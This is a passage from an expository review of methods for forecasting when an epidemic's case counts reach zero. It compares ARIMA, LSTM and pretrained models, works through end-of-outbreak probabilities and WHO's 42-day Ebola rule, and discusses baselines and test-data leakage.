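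The LSTM had an unfair advantage because Ma and colleagues chose its settings using its error on the seven test days. It beat the transmission model by only about four cases a day in Sanya and one in Beihai, and that choice could easily account for the difference. Even so, the LSTM's forecasts in Sanya missed by an average of 13 cases a day, or about three times the actual counts.

The Shanghai results also show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. ARIMA gave the worst forecast of the three models, although it had the lowest average error on the 61 days used for fitting (947 cases a day, compared with 1,050 for the LSTM and 2,840 for the transmission model).

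### Combining ARIMA and LSTM

A hybrid model combines the two methods by fitting an ARIMA model, training an LSTM on its residuals, and adding the two forecasts. The ARIMA model is meant to capture the linear part of the series, and the LSTM is meant to capture any nonlinear pattern in what is left.

*Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting* (Mahmud, Noor and colleagues, 2025) compared ARIMA, an LSTM and a hybrid of the two on Malaysian data from January to September 2021. For new cases, the typical error was 1,603 for ARIMA, 1,831 for the LSTM and 1,582 for the hybrid. For deaths, it was 60, 156 and 59. For recoveries, the errors of ARIMA and the hybrid differed by less than one case. The paper's tables show a lower error for ARIMA than for the LSTM on all three series, although the abstract describes the LSTM as an improvement on ARIMA. The LSTM's larger errors aren't surprising, since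 an LSTM with 200 units has more than 160,000 weights and the study had about 220 daily counts before the test period.

They also ran Diebold-Mariano tests, which check whether two forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. Only one comparison was significant: the hybrid beat ARIMA on deaths, with a p-value of 0.021. That p-value seems to come from a comparison over just seven days. During that week, ARIMA forecast about 225 deaths a day while the actual number ranged from 292 to 592, so the hybrid was being compared with a very poor forecast. Over the longer test period, the hybrid's average absolute error for deaths was slightly higher than ARIMA's.

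A hybrid also does little to correct a long-range ARIMA forecast. An LSTM's output is bounded, so it can shift the ARIMA path only by a limited amount. Suppose the city's ARIMA forecast falls by 4.95 cases a day and the LSTM can add at most 15 cases. The forecast then reaches zero about three days later, on day 23 instead of day 20. Mahmud and colleagues used d = 4 for new cases, which makes the long-range ARIMA forecast a cubic curve. Over a few months, a bounded correction could not keep that curve near a plausible count.

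### Pretrained models

Chronos and TimesFM were trained on large collections of other time series and can forecast a new one without further training. This makes them attractive for an epidemic with only a few weeks of data.

Panja and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. Their 40 datasets cover eight diseases, though 21 of the datasets are about COVID-19, and each has between 60 and 2,088 time points. The models forecast 7, 14 and 30 days ahead for daily data, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead for weekly data, and up to two years ahead for monthly data. At the shortest horizon, Chronos-2, the newer version of Chronos, had an average rank of 2.0 among the 15 models, and TimesFM had 2.4. The next best model had 5.7. The LSTM placed tenth, with an average rank of 9.4. The pretrained models also led at the longer horizons.

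The LSTM's results varied widely. On tuberculosis in China, with 60 monthly counts for each of 31 provinces, it scored 199.9% on an error measure with a maximum of 200%. A score that high means the network forecast almost no cases, or a negative number, while the provinces were reporting roughly 2,000 a month on average. Chronos-2 scored 9.3% on the same data. Panja and colleagues left the models at their default settings, so the result is better evidence about untuned networks than about what a careful forecaster could achieve with an LSTM. It still shows that a model can forecast zero for reasons unrelated to the disease.

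The benchmark's simplest model, which is supposed to repeat the last value, had an average rank of 10.3, but its errors suggest that it did something else. In the Czech COVID-19 data, which end in May 2024, it missed by 217 cases a day per region, while the pretrained models missed by less than one. Repeating the last count is unlikely to be that far off in a week when other models are nearly exact, but forecasting the average of the whole pandemic could be. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much better the pretrained models are than a sensible simple forecast.

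Two of the datasets are particularly relevant to short epidemics. The Spanish one covers 19 regions for 65 days from March to May 2020, mostly the decline of the first wave. The Chilean one covers 97 days in 15 series, and 71% of its counts are zero. The table gives the typical error in cases per day.

| Data | Horizon | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 7 days | 12.8 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
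| Spain | 14 days | 28.7 | 25.6 | 24.0 |
| Chile | 7 days | 3.5 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Chile | 14 days | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

In Spain, the pretrained models beat the LSTM at one week but not at two. In Chile, the LSTM beat both at one week and came between them at two. These differences are small, and each comes from a single test period, so they don't show that the LSTM is the better choice. But the pretrained models' large average lead may not hold on a short series. Zeros alone don't seem to explain the weaker results in Spain and Chile. In the Chinese COVID-19 data, which cover 320 days and are 75% zeros, the pretrained models' scaled errors were about a third of the LSTM's.

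The benchmark also leaves out ARIMA. It scores only single-number forecasts, so it doesn't test whether any model's prediction intervals are reliable. The datasets are public, and most are older than the pretrained models. TimesFM was trained partly on real series, which may have included some of these datasets.

Jafari and colleagues got a less favourable result for pretraining. They tested several older versions of Chronos without further training on influenza. The best of these had a squared error of 1.247 four weeks ahead, better than ARIMA's but well above the direct LSTM's 0.735. With 1,000 weeks of influenza data per region, the LSTM could learn the seasonal pattern from those data alone. Pretraining on a related series did help PatchTST, a transformer network that processes a series in short segments. Its average squared error was 0.439 when trained only on influenza-like illness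 and 0.412 when first trained on influenza hospital admissions. Most of the improvement was in forecasts three and four weeks ahead.

### American influenza seasons

Every comparison described so far was made after the outcome was known, which gives researchers many chances to adjust their models. The American forecasting hubs are a stricter test because teams submit their forecasts before the data arrive. In the influenza hub, FluSight, the CDC combines weekly forecasts from about 30 teams (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). The hub's baseline forecast is that hospital admissions will stay at their current level.

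Plain ARIMA has struggled to beat a forecast that repeats the latest value. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* compared ARIMA models for the American states over the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. Models trained on the original data had an error at least 21% higher than that baseline's. The same type of model, trained on an enlarged dataset, had an error 11% to 22% lower than the baseline's. The short history of the admissions data seems to have limited ARIMA's accuracy more than its linear form did.

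In the second of those winters, an LSTM had the best score of the individual models at every horizon in *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, but it missed the peak in the last two weeks of December 2023. The researchers suggest that it had learned too much from the previous season, its only training data.

Good results in one season often don't last. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) evaluates a neural network that generates whole epidemic curves. In live forecasting, the network ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25 on the hub's main score, but only 11th in 2024–25 on a version of the score that adjusts for difficulty. When the researchers later ran an improved version of the network on the 2023–24 season, it ranked fifth of 32. The gap between 24th and fifth is a reason to be cautious about retrospective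 comparisons.

According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, a simple linear model that breaks the series into a few growing, shrinking or oscillating patterns beat both the baseline and one of the hub's historically strongest models in the first five weeks of the 2024–25 season.

Adding some epidemiology can also improve a simple model. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each forecast by a factor that shrinks as the forecast cases add up, to represent people becoming immune. This reduced ARIMA's average error by 10% for COVID-19 admissions and by 17.6% for influenza. The improvement was larger for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

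However, this adjustment alone can make a forecast fall toward zero. Suppose ARIMA forecasts a constant 100 cases a day for the city. If each forecast case reduces later forecasts by 0.05%, the adjusted forecast halves every 14 days. Gibson and colleagues estimated the size of the reduction from the errors of earlier forecasts. The method noticeably improved COVID-19 forecasts only around peaks, so their results are not evidence that it forecasts the end of a decline well.

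### Equal accuracy, different endings

Models that are about equally accurate over a few days can disagree completely about how an epidemic ends. *Evaluating short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases among different epidemiological models* (Li, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) compares a growth curve, in which the cumulative count has to level off, with an SIR (susceptible–infected–removed) model and ARIMA, all fitted to the same American case counts from 2020.

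| Model | Path of daily cases | Total by end of 2020 | Total by end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth curve | Falling | 13.1 million | 13.4 million |
| SIR | Rising | 106.1 million | 187.3 million |
| ARIMA | Flat | 10.0 million | 22.0 million |

The highest projection for the end of 2021 is 14 times the lowest. None of the three was close, since the United States had recorded about 20 million cases by the end of 2020 and more than 50 million by the end of 2021.

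Li and colleagues also tested the models, along with other growth curves, on three-day forecasts in the 20 countries with the most cases. They began with seven days of data and refitted the models as more arrived. ARIMA performed below average in every country, mainly because of its poor forecasts in the early weeks. Later in the data, all the models performed about equally well, so a three-day test at that stage could not have shown whether to trust the curve that was ending or the one that was rising.

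The invented city has the same problem. A straight-line forecast gives 65 cases on day 7, and a forecast with a constant halving time gives 71. Random variation in a count that size is about eight cases, so one week's data isn't enough to choose between them. By day 14, the forecasts are 31 and 50, and the data would begin to show which is more accurate, but the straight-line forecast would then be only six days from zero.

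### Choosing by length, horizon and zeros

The evidence for training an LSTM from scratch on fewer than about 100 counts is weak. Its best results on series that short come from Ma and colleagues, who tuned it on the test data. ARIMA is easier to check, but it should be fitted to the logarithms of the counts when cases are falling. A pretrained model is a reasonable choice for a second forecast because it doesn't have to learn everything from the short series. With a thousand or more counts that include several past waves, a network trained on the disease becomes a serious option, and the results of Jafari and colleagues favour one that forecasts all the weeks at once.

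For forecasts a few days ahead, the quality of the recent data usually matters more than the choice of model. At two to four weeks, the pretrained models and the direct networks have the best record, though mostly on diseases with long histories. Beyond four weeks, the comparisons are of little use for a single wave. Panja and colleagues tested weekly series up to 12 weeks ahead, but their shortest weekly series had 92 counts. The city has 45 daily counts and needs a forecast for 93 days. For that forecast, the assumption behind ARIMA on logarithms, a constant percentage fall, is at least explicit.

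Series with many zeros need a model of whole numbers. In the Chilean data, DeepAR had the lowest average absolute error at seven days, 1.4 cases, compared with 2.9 for Chronos-2 and 5.7 for TimesFM. But Huang's simple negative binomial regression beat DeepAR on all four Japanese diseases, so a forecaster with a short series should try the regression first. When a series already consists mostly of zeros, forecasters also need to know how likely another case is, which these comparisons don't test.

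## Turning a forecast into a date

A forecast gives a range of counts for each future day, so the forecaster needs a rule for choosing a single date from those ranges. The choice of rule can affect the date as much as the choice of model. For the invented city, a single ARIMA model has cases reaching zero on day 9, day 20 or day 48, depending on which line on the chart the forecaster uses.

### New York, May 2020

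*Time Series Analysis and Correlation of Subway Turnstile Usage and COVID-19 Prevalence* (Fathi-Kazerooni, Rojas-Cessa and colleagues, 2020) applied an LSTM and ARIMA models to New York City's first wave of COVID-19, using data from 1 March to 15 May 2020. Deaths peaked on 7 April.

The LSTM estimated each day's deaths from the average number of passengers entering subway stations on that day and earlier days, so it did not forecast future deaths. With entries from the same day and each of the previous 25 days as input, it accounted for 96% of the variation in deaths on the test days, and its typical error was about 26 deaths. With entries from only the same day and the day two weeks earlier, the typical error was 78. The researchers treat this as evidence that subway use and deaths were linked, but the evidence is weak because the city had only one wave that spring, and anything else that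 changed in the same weeks might have fitted just as well.

They fitted ARIMA models to the daily counts alone to estimate the dates, but don't report p, d or q. They also ran the models backwards in time to estimate when the first case and first death occurred.

| Event | How they read the date | Projected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | Lower 95% bound reaches zero | 16 May | 28 July |
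| No cases | Upper 95% bound reaches zero | 26 June | None given |
| First case | Range from the backward forecast | 28 January to 24 February | 29 February |
| First death | Range from the backward forecast | 7 to 21 March | 11 March |

The model thus predicted that deaths would reach zero on the first day after the data ended. But according to Welch (2020), a reporter for the local news site THE CITY, New York's three-day average of deaths didn't stay below 30 until 11 June. Fathi-Kazerooni and colleagues attribute the gap between projected and reported dates to the model's reliance on past data. That explains part of the gap, but their way of reading dates from the forecast would have given wrong dates even with a good model.

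### What the bounds mean

A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the possible counts at each end. The lower bound for deaths reaches zero on 16 May, so that is the earliest date on which the model gives even a roughly 2.5% chance that deaths will be zero or less. The upper bound for cases reaches zero on 26 June, when the model gives roughly a 97.5% chance that cases will be zero or less. Fathi-Kazerooni and colleagues could not have used the upper bound to report a date for deaths, because it never reaches zero.

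The three dates at the start of this section come from a random walk with drift, ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, fitted to the city's raw counts. With a fall of 4.95 cases a day and daily noise of 10 cases, the lower bound reaches zero on day 9, the central forecast on day 20 and the upper bound on day 48. With ARIMA(0,2,0), the interval widens faster than the central forecast falls, so the lower bound reaches zero on day 4 and the upper bound rises indefinitely. A lower bound that reaches zero soon after the data end is a sign of a wide interval, so using it to date the end of the epidemic gives an earlier date when the data are noisier.

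Both bounds also describe one day at a time, but the date when cases first reach zero depends on every day up to then. If the city's daily counts vary independently around the halving curve, there is a 10% chance of no cases on day 76, but a 51% chance of at least one day without cases by then. Standard forecast charts don't show the second probability.

### Was there a day without deaths?

The reported date, 28 July, is also a problem because New York counts deaths by the date of death, so the figures for recent days keep rising as death records arrive (NYC Open Data, *COVID-19 Daily Counts of Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths User Guide*, 2020). On 13 July, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced that nobody had died of the virus on 11 July. A week later, the count for that day had risen to 13, according to NPR's *NYC's Day With No COVID-19 Deaths* (2020). Welch found that this was the sixth day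 in two weeks for which the health department had first reported zero, and that it had already revised the other five upwards. A day's count took a median of five days to level off.

If deaths followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 13 a day, a true zero would occur about twice in a million days. With an average of 3 a day, it would occur about one day in 20. The zero on 28 July may therefore have been another preliminary figure, and the paper doesn't report how long afterward the researchers took the count. The city still publishes the series, so anyone scoring the forecast should use the current figure for 28 July instead of the one in the paper.

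If the date holds, the forecast for deaths was 73 days too early. The forecast for cases was also wrong. On 13 July, 17 days after the projected end of cases, NPR reported 56 new hospital patients and a rising infection rate among people in their twenties.

### Simulating the date

The remedy is to simulate many possible futures and note when each one reaches zero. The steps are the same for any model that can generate random paths:

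1. Define the event exactly, such as the first day with no reported cases, the first run of 42 days without a case, or the last case.
2. Draw one set of model coefficients from the range that the data allow and, if recent counts are incomplete, one nowcast.
3. Draw a count for the next day from the model's distribution, add it to the series, and repeat until the end of the horizon.
4. Record the first date on which the path meets the condition (its first-passage date), or record that it never did.
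5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the share of all paths that arrived by each date.

An ARIMA model on the log scale needs an extra step because its simulated paths never reach zero. The forecaster can treat each simulated value as an expected count and draw a whole number from a distribution with that mean. An LSTM has to predict a distribution, as DeepAR does, and its paths are best divided among networks trained with different seeds. With 2,000 paths, the sampling error in a 50% probability is about one percentage point, so the number of paths is rarely the main source of error.

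The simplest calculation for the city needs no simulation. It assumes that the expected count keeps halving every 14 days and that each day's count is an independent Poisson draw with that mean. The chance that a day with expected count λ has at least one case is 1 − e^(−λ), and multiplying these chances together gives the probability that every day so far has had a case. That product falls below one half on day 76, which is the median date of the first day without cases. The chance that a day without cases has occurred is 5% by day 63 and passes 95% by day 88.

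Day 76 is a poor date for the end of the epidemic. The expected number of new cases in the city is still 2.3 a day at that point, with 46 more expected in total, and the chance of at least one new case the next day is 89%.

The last case comes much later. Under the same assumptions, the number of cases after a given day follows a Poisson distribution whose mean, m, is the expected number still to come. The chance of no more cases is e^(−m), which reaches one half on day 161, when m falls to ln(2), or 0.69. The chance that the last case has already occurred is 5% by about day 132 and 95% by day 214.

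These ranges ignore uncertainty in the halving time. With log-scale noise of 10% a day, the city's daily fall of 0.050, estimated from 44 daily changes, has a standard error of 0.015. Across the 95% range for that fall, the halving time runs from 9 to 35 days, and the median first day without cases runs from about day 50 to day 176. The spread grows from 25 days (day 63 to day 88) to about four months. This is why the procedure includes step 2, although it is the easiest step to skip.

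### Paths that never arrive

If the city had only 14 days of data, the standard error of the daily fall would be 0.028, and about 4% of the draws would have a flat or rising trend. Paths with such a trend may not reach zero within any horizon the forecaster simulates. Leaving these paths out makes the epidemic look shorter than the model implies.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 paths haven't reached zero after a year, and that the median date among the other 700 is day 80. By day 80, 350 of the 1,000 paths have reached zero, so the chance of zero by then is 35%. The true median is the date when the 500th path reaches zero, which is later. If more than half of the paths don't reach zero within the year, there is no median date in that period, and the forecaster can report only the probability of reaching zero by the end of it.

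A single forecast date doesn't show how uncertain the timing is. A forecast such as "a 35% chance by day 80, 50% by day 110 and 70% within a year" takes one more line, and a health department can use it to estimate how likely it is to need its contact tracers in the autumn.

### From separate days to chains of infection

Independent daily counts are a poor model of an epidemic's end because a day without cases has no effect on the next day's count. A simulated epidemic can therefore restart after it has ended. In about one in seven simulated futures, a new case appears after 42 consecutive days without one. With a generation interval of five days and no infected travellers, nobody would be left to transmit the infection by then.

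A model of chains of infection avoids this. Suppose each case infects a random number of people, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.78 (the city's R), and those people all become cases exactly five days later. The expected count still halves every 14 days, so it follows the same smooth curve as before.

One case has a 46% chance of infecting nobody, so its chain has a 54% chance of surviving one generation. If the chance of surviving n generations is u, the chance of surviving n + 1 is 1 − e^(−0.78u). Repeating the formula gives 34% after two generations, 12% after five and 0.25% after 20. The city had about 553 cases in its last five days, and the chance that all of their chains have ended reaches one half on day 109. That is 52 days earlier than the date from independent counts.

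On day 109, the expected number of cases still to come is about 9. In the chain model, half of the possible futures have no more cases, and the other half have about 18 on average. A model with independent counts spreads the same 9 cases thinly over the following weeks, so almost every future has a few.

| Event in the city | How counts arise | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
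| First day without cases | Independent Poisson counts | Day 63 | Day 76 | Day 88 |
| Last case | Independent Poisson counts | Day 132 | Day 161 | Day 214 |
| Last case | Chains, Poisson infections | Day 80 | Day 109 | Day 162 |
| Last case | Chains, clustered infections | Day 65 | Day 94 | Day 146 |

Day 161 is therefore a cautious date. If infection spreads as in the chain model with Poisson infections, the epidemic has about a 95% chance of being over by then. The 5% and 95% dates are 82 days apart, even though the model is given the exact value of R.

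The repeated formula above is a simple use of a probability generating function, a single expression that contains the chances of 0, 1, 2 and more cases. Boudreau and St-Onge extend the technique to whole series of reported counts, with several age groups and incomplete reporting. Their distributions closely match those from simulated epidemics and take much less computing. The method treats the number of people who can still catch the disease as constant, so a forecaster who applies it to a decline has to use a value of R that already accounts for the immunity built up during the wave.

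### Clustered transmission

Clustered infections make days without cases more common. If the expected daily count is 1, a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.5 gives a 58% chance of no cases, compared with 37% for a Poisson distribution.

A forecaster can't use the same k at every level of the epidemic, however. With k = 0.5 and an expected count of 100, 7% of days would have no cases, and the city's median first day without cases would be day 9. The value 0.5 describes how much individuals differ in the number of people they infect, and those differences largely average out when 100 people are each infecting others.

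In the chain model, the forecaster can apply k to each infected person instead. With R at 0.78 and k = 0.5, a case infects nobody 62% of the time, compared with 46% in the Poisson version. If three people could cause new cases today, the chance of having none is 24% instead of 10%. The median first day without cases moves from day 76 to about day 66, and the median last case from day 109 to day 94. Clustering makes the epidemic end earlier because most chains die out quickly, although the few that survive can grow large.

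### Cases from elsewhere

All these dates assume that nobody brings the infection in. If one infected traveller arrived every 30 days on average, at random times, the chance that a 42-day stretch contained no arrival would be e^(−42/30), or about 25%. It would take 92 days on average to complete the first such stretch, even if none of the travellers infected anyone.

At the city's R, each arrival leads to an average of 4.6 cases, counting the traveller. The expected count then settles at about 0.15 a day. The first day without cases comes only about one day later. But the last case no longer has a date, and in a simulation that includes arrivals, close to 100% of paths will never reach a last case. For a disease near elimination, travel-associated cases become one of the main things to model, and O'Reilly lists them among three research priorities at that stage.

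### The probability that an outbreak is over

Once cases stop appearing, the forecaster also knows the time since the last one, which the falling curve didn't contain. The end-of-outbreak probability uses this time to give the probability that no further cases will occur, given the dates of all the cases so far.

Let S(a) be the share of onward cases that fall ill more than a days after the person who infected them. Someone who fell ill a days ago can then expect to account for R × S(a) cases that have yet to appear. If the number of onward infections follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the outbreak is over is

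P(over) = exp(−R × [S(a1) + S(a2) + … + S(an)])

where a1 to an are the days since each of the n cases fell ill. The formula covers only direct infections by known cases. That is enough, because if they cause no more cases, there can't be a later generation.

Suppose that the last five patients in an Ebola outbreak fell ill on the same day, earlier cases were long enough ago to ignore, and R is 0.5. Suppose also that the gap between linked cases follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 15.3 days, the value that Ogi-Gittins and colleagues used, and a standard deviation of about 9 days.

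| Days since the last five fell ill | Onward cases still to appear | Expected further cases | Probability that it is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 84% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 14 | 48% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 21 | 22% | 0.55 | 57% |
| 28 | 9% | 0.22 | 80% |
| 42 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 97% |

The probability passes 95% on day 39 if R is 0.5 and on day 43 if R is 1. Doubling R adds only four days because few gaps between linked cases are as long as 39 days. An error in the distribution of those gaps, especially in its long tail, would change the date more.

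Missed cases matter even more. If a sixth person fell ill unnoticed 20 days after the other five, the risk of further cases on day 42 is 12% instead of 3%. A 42-day wait is too short if two cases in a row are missed, because with 15.3 days between cases, the next person in the chain falls ill on about day 46. If surveillance detects half of all cases, it misses two in a row a quarter of the time.

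Nobody knows the dates of missed cases, so the formula can't include them directly. A forecaster can instead simulate outbreaks in which health workers record each case with a fixed probability, keep the simulations whose records match the real ones, and count how many of those have further cases. This method requires an estimate of the share of cases that surveillance catches, which is often poorly known. For the Équateur outbreak, halving that estimate delayed the date for withdrawing the response team by five weeks.

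An estimate of R from the last weeks of an outbreak reflects the isolation wards and contact tracing of those weeks. It may therefore be too low for a missed chain of transmission that continues after the response team leaves.

### The 42-day rule

WHO's 42-day wait for Ebola covers two incubation periods of up to 21 days each. Someone infected on the last possible day should fall ill within the first 21 days. If that case is missed, the next 21 days leave time for anyone that person infected to fall ill. The wait is the same whether an outbreak had five cases or 5,000, and however good surveillance is. *Renewed Confirmed-Case Reporting in Health Zones* (2026) cites modelling that found that 42 days gives high confidence that an outbreak is over only if surveillance detects cases reliably.

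According to *Renewed Confirmed-Case Reporting in Health Zones*, the 42 days run from the last possible exposure to a confirmed case, which can be weeks after that patient fell ill. The worked example above counts from the onset of illness, so the official wait is longer than the table suggests.

The same study measured how often cases return after a shorter quiet period. During the 2026 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 17 of 51 affected health zones had gone 21 days without a new confirmed case by 2 August. Ten of them then reported one after a further 2 to 42 days. The other seven had reported none by the end of the study, but two had completed their 21 days only the day before. The researcher kept all seven in the calculation for as long as there were data on them. Forecasters should do the same with simulated paths that haven't reached zero. The estimated chance of another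 case was 20% within a week of the 21-day mark and 56% within four weeks, but these figures are rough because they come from only 17 zones. The researcher also couldn't tell from the reports whether a new case came from a missed chain of transmission, a neighbouring zone or a late laboratory result.

Health zones next to a zone with recent cases seem to have been less likely to reach 42 days without a new infection, although the numbers are too small to prove it. Only two of the 17 zones, Goma and Miti-Murhesa, had no neighbouring zone with recent cases. Both were among the four zones that had reached 42 days by 27 August, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Four DRC Health Zones Mark 42 Days With No New Ebola Infections*.

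### Uganda's two dates

The 42-day rule gave two end dates for Uganda's 2026 outbreak, 30 days apart. *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak* (Muhumuza, 2026) reported that the health ministry declared the country free of Ebola on 28 July, counting from 16 June, when it said the last patient had left hospital. But *New Ebola Case Found in Uganda Two Weeks After Last Case* (allAfrica, 2026) reported on 23 June that a Congolese national had tested positive the day before, ending a run of 17 days without a case.

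TravelHealthPro's *Ebola disease in Uganda* (2026) explains that the July date marked 42 days without a new locally transmitted case, whereas WHO counted from the last patient of any kind. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that this patient, an imported case, left care on 16 July after a second negative test. The 42 days therefore ended on 27 August. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) calls the July announcement the interruption of local transmission and the August one the end of the outbreak. Both are reasonable uses of "zero", and someone scoring a forecast would have to choose between them beforehand.

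The rule also depends heavily on imported cases. AABB's *Uganda Declares End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that only five of Uganda's 20 cases came from local transmission. The other 15 were imported between 15 May and 22 June, about one every two or three days. At that rate, 42 days without an imported case would be extremely unlikely, so the countdown could finish only because importations had nearly stopped. Muhumuza reports that Uganda had suspended public transport and flights to and from Congo, which may have helped. An ARIMA or LSTM model fitted to Uganda's case counts would have had no information about the border or the epidemic in Congo.

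Five weeks after the August declaration, an infected man travelled through Uganda after illegally crossing the closed border from Congo. He flew on to Nairobi and became Kenya's first case, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Did Nigeria And Kenya's Ebola Patients Cross Paths In Uganda Airport?*. Nigeria's first patient also flew out of Uganda, in early October, but accounts of that case differ. An official of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, told reporters that the patient had spent two weeks in Uganda and that the source of the infection was unknown. One theory was contact with the Kenyan patient at Entebbe airport. In response to reports that the patient had been in eastern Congo on business, Uganda's health ministry said that the patient had passed through Uganda without symptoms and that the place of infection was still under investigation, according to New Vision's *No active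 Ebola case in Uganda* (2026).

If the patient caught the virus in Congo, the case is irrelevant to the August declaration. If the patient caught it in Uganda from someone other than the Kenyan traveller, then surveillance missed at least one infection there, either in a chain that lasted beyond the 42 days or in a new one from across the border. On 21 October, Uganda had no confirmed active case.

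## Testing the forecast before relying on it

A forecaster can test a model by withholding the latest data, forecasting that period and comparing the forecast with what happened. The invented city's 45 days of data are enough to test forecasts one or two weeks ahead, but the dates of interest are 60 to 160 days away. Testing a forecast of the zero date therefore requires data from other epidemics and error measures that still work when counts are small.

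### Rolling-origin tests

The forecast origin is the last day of data that the model may use. In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster chooses one origin and scores the forecast against everything after it. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster scores one forecast, moves the origin forward by a day or a week, refits the model and repeats. A rolling-origin test shows whether a good result depended on the choice of origin. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* used a single split, so all its Chinese series had the same 40-month test period, from November 2021 to February 2025. China's strict COVID-19 controls ended during that period, and that one event may have affected many of the results.

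At each origin, the forecaster should also choose the model's settings again, using only the data up to that day. Choosing p, d and q once on the full series lets later data influence every earlier forecast.

If the city's model needs at least 30 days for fitting, there are nine possible origins for a seven-day forecast, two for a 14-day forecast and none for forecasts longer than 15 days. A one-day-ahead test has plenty of origins, but it is weak evidence that the model can be trusted 60 days ahead, because the city's straight-line and constant-halving forecasts differ by only about a tenth of a case after one day.

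Bosse and colleagues show that if a forecast has the wrong average growth rate, its error on the log scale is the error in the rate multiplied by the number of days ahead. An error of 0.01 a day in the city's rate of decline puts the forecast off by 7% after a week and by a factor of 1.8 after 60 days. It also moves the date when the expected count falls below 1 from day 93 to day 77 if the forecast decline is too fast, or to day 117 if it is too slow.

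Real forecasts also get worse the further ahead they look. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error in forecasts of daily cases, scored on the log scale so that it is roughly a relative error, rose from 0.184 in the first week to 0.501 in the fourth. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) shows that American forecasts of weekly deaths had about 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times those at one week. Most of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again. A forecast of zero is also too low if the epidemic rebounds.

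### Two baselines to beat

A baseline is a simple forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. The usual one repeats the last observed value. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* explains that if a series is a random walk, no method can beat this baseline except by luck.

Over a long decline, however, a forecast that repeats the last value is too easy to beat. Repeating the city's count of 100 gives an error of 95 cases on day 60, while forecasting zero from day 20 onwards gives an error of only five. A harder test is to assume a constant proportional fall, estimating the halving time from the last two or three weeks and continuing the decline at that rate, which gives the city 93 days. Anyone who publishes a much earlier or later date should be able to show that their model beat this rule on past declines.

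In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) ran both baselines alongside 13 teams' forecasts from October to December 2020. They published their evaluation plan before the first forecast. The table gives the average weighted interval score for weekly cases. This score is an error in cases that also takes the forecast's range into account, so lower is better.

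| Country | Weeks ahead | Last value | Latest proportional change | Median of teams' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 12,998 | 10,522 | 8,094 |
| Germany | 2 | 25,543 | 26,195 | 25,017 |
| Poland | 1 | 18,119 | 11,917 | 8,862 |
| Poland | 2 | 35,107 | 34,212 | 24,620 |

One week ahead, extending the latest proportional change was clearly more accurate than repeating the last value, but the advantage had disappeared by the second week. German cases were flat for about half of the period, which suited the last-value forecast. Even the combined forecast was barely more accurate than the last-value forecast for Germany two weeks ahead.

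Whether a model beats the baseline can depend on the choice of baseline and on the season. *Mind the Baseline* compared ten kinds of baseline on data from the forecasting hubs. Depending on the baseline, 10% to 93% of the influenza models beat it. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), six of 23 models beat the hub's baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second.

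A baseline should have a range as well as a central line, usually calculated from the errors the same rule made in the past. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that a flat baseline beat most teams while cases were rising or falling. A flat line is wrong at such times, but the baseline's range was wide enough to make up for that, while the teams' ranges were too narrow.

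### Leaks from the test period

A leak of information from the test period into the training data makes a model look better than it is.

In neural-network studies, test data often leaks into training because forecasters cut the series into windows before splitting it. Suppose the forecaster shuffles the city's 38 seven-day windows and holds back a fifth for testing. If the window that predicts day 30 is held back, the count for day 30 is still an input to the windows that predict days 31 to 37, most of which are in the training set. Splitting the series by date first prevents this, as *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer* did. *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data* split 209 weeks into 177 for training and 32 for testing, then cut six-week windows within each part, which left 171 training examples and 26 test examples. Losing examples this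 way is a serious problem in a short epidemic series, which may be why forecasters are tempted to skip this step.

Decomposing a series into components can leak test data into training, just as a centred moving average over the whole series can. *CEEMDAN-decomposed time series forecasting of reported hepatitis B cases* took its scaling values from the training months alone. It also decomposed the monthly series and forecast each component separately. The decomposition needs the same care as the scaling, because decomposing the whole series would let the test months affect the components the network trains on.

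Rescaling the counts with the full series is an easy mistake to overlook because rescaling seems like a formality. Suppose the forecaster hides the city's last 14 days, so that the training counts run from 883 down to 200. If the scale comes from the full series, its bottom is 100 cases, the lowest count in the hidden part. A network whose output cannot go below the bottom of the scale may then level off at exactly the right number. The test result would look excellent, even though the network could never forecast zero cases.

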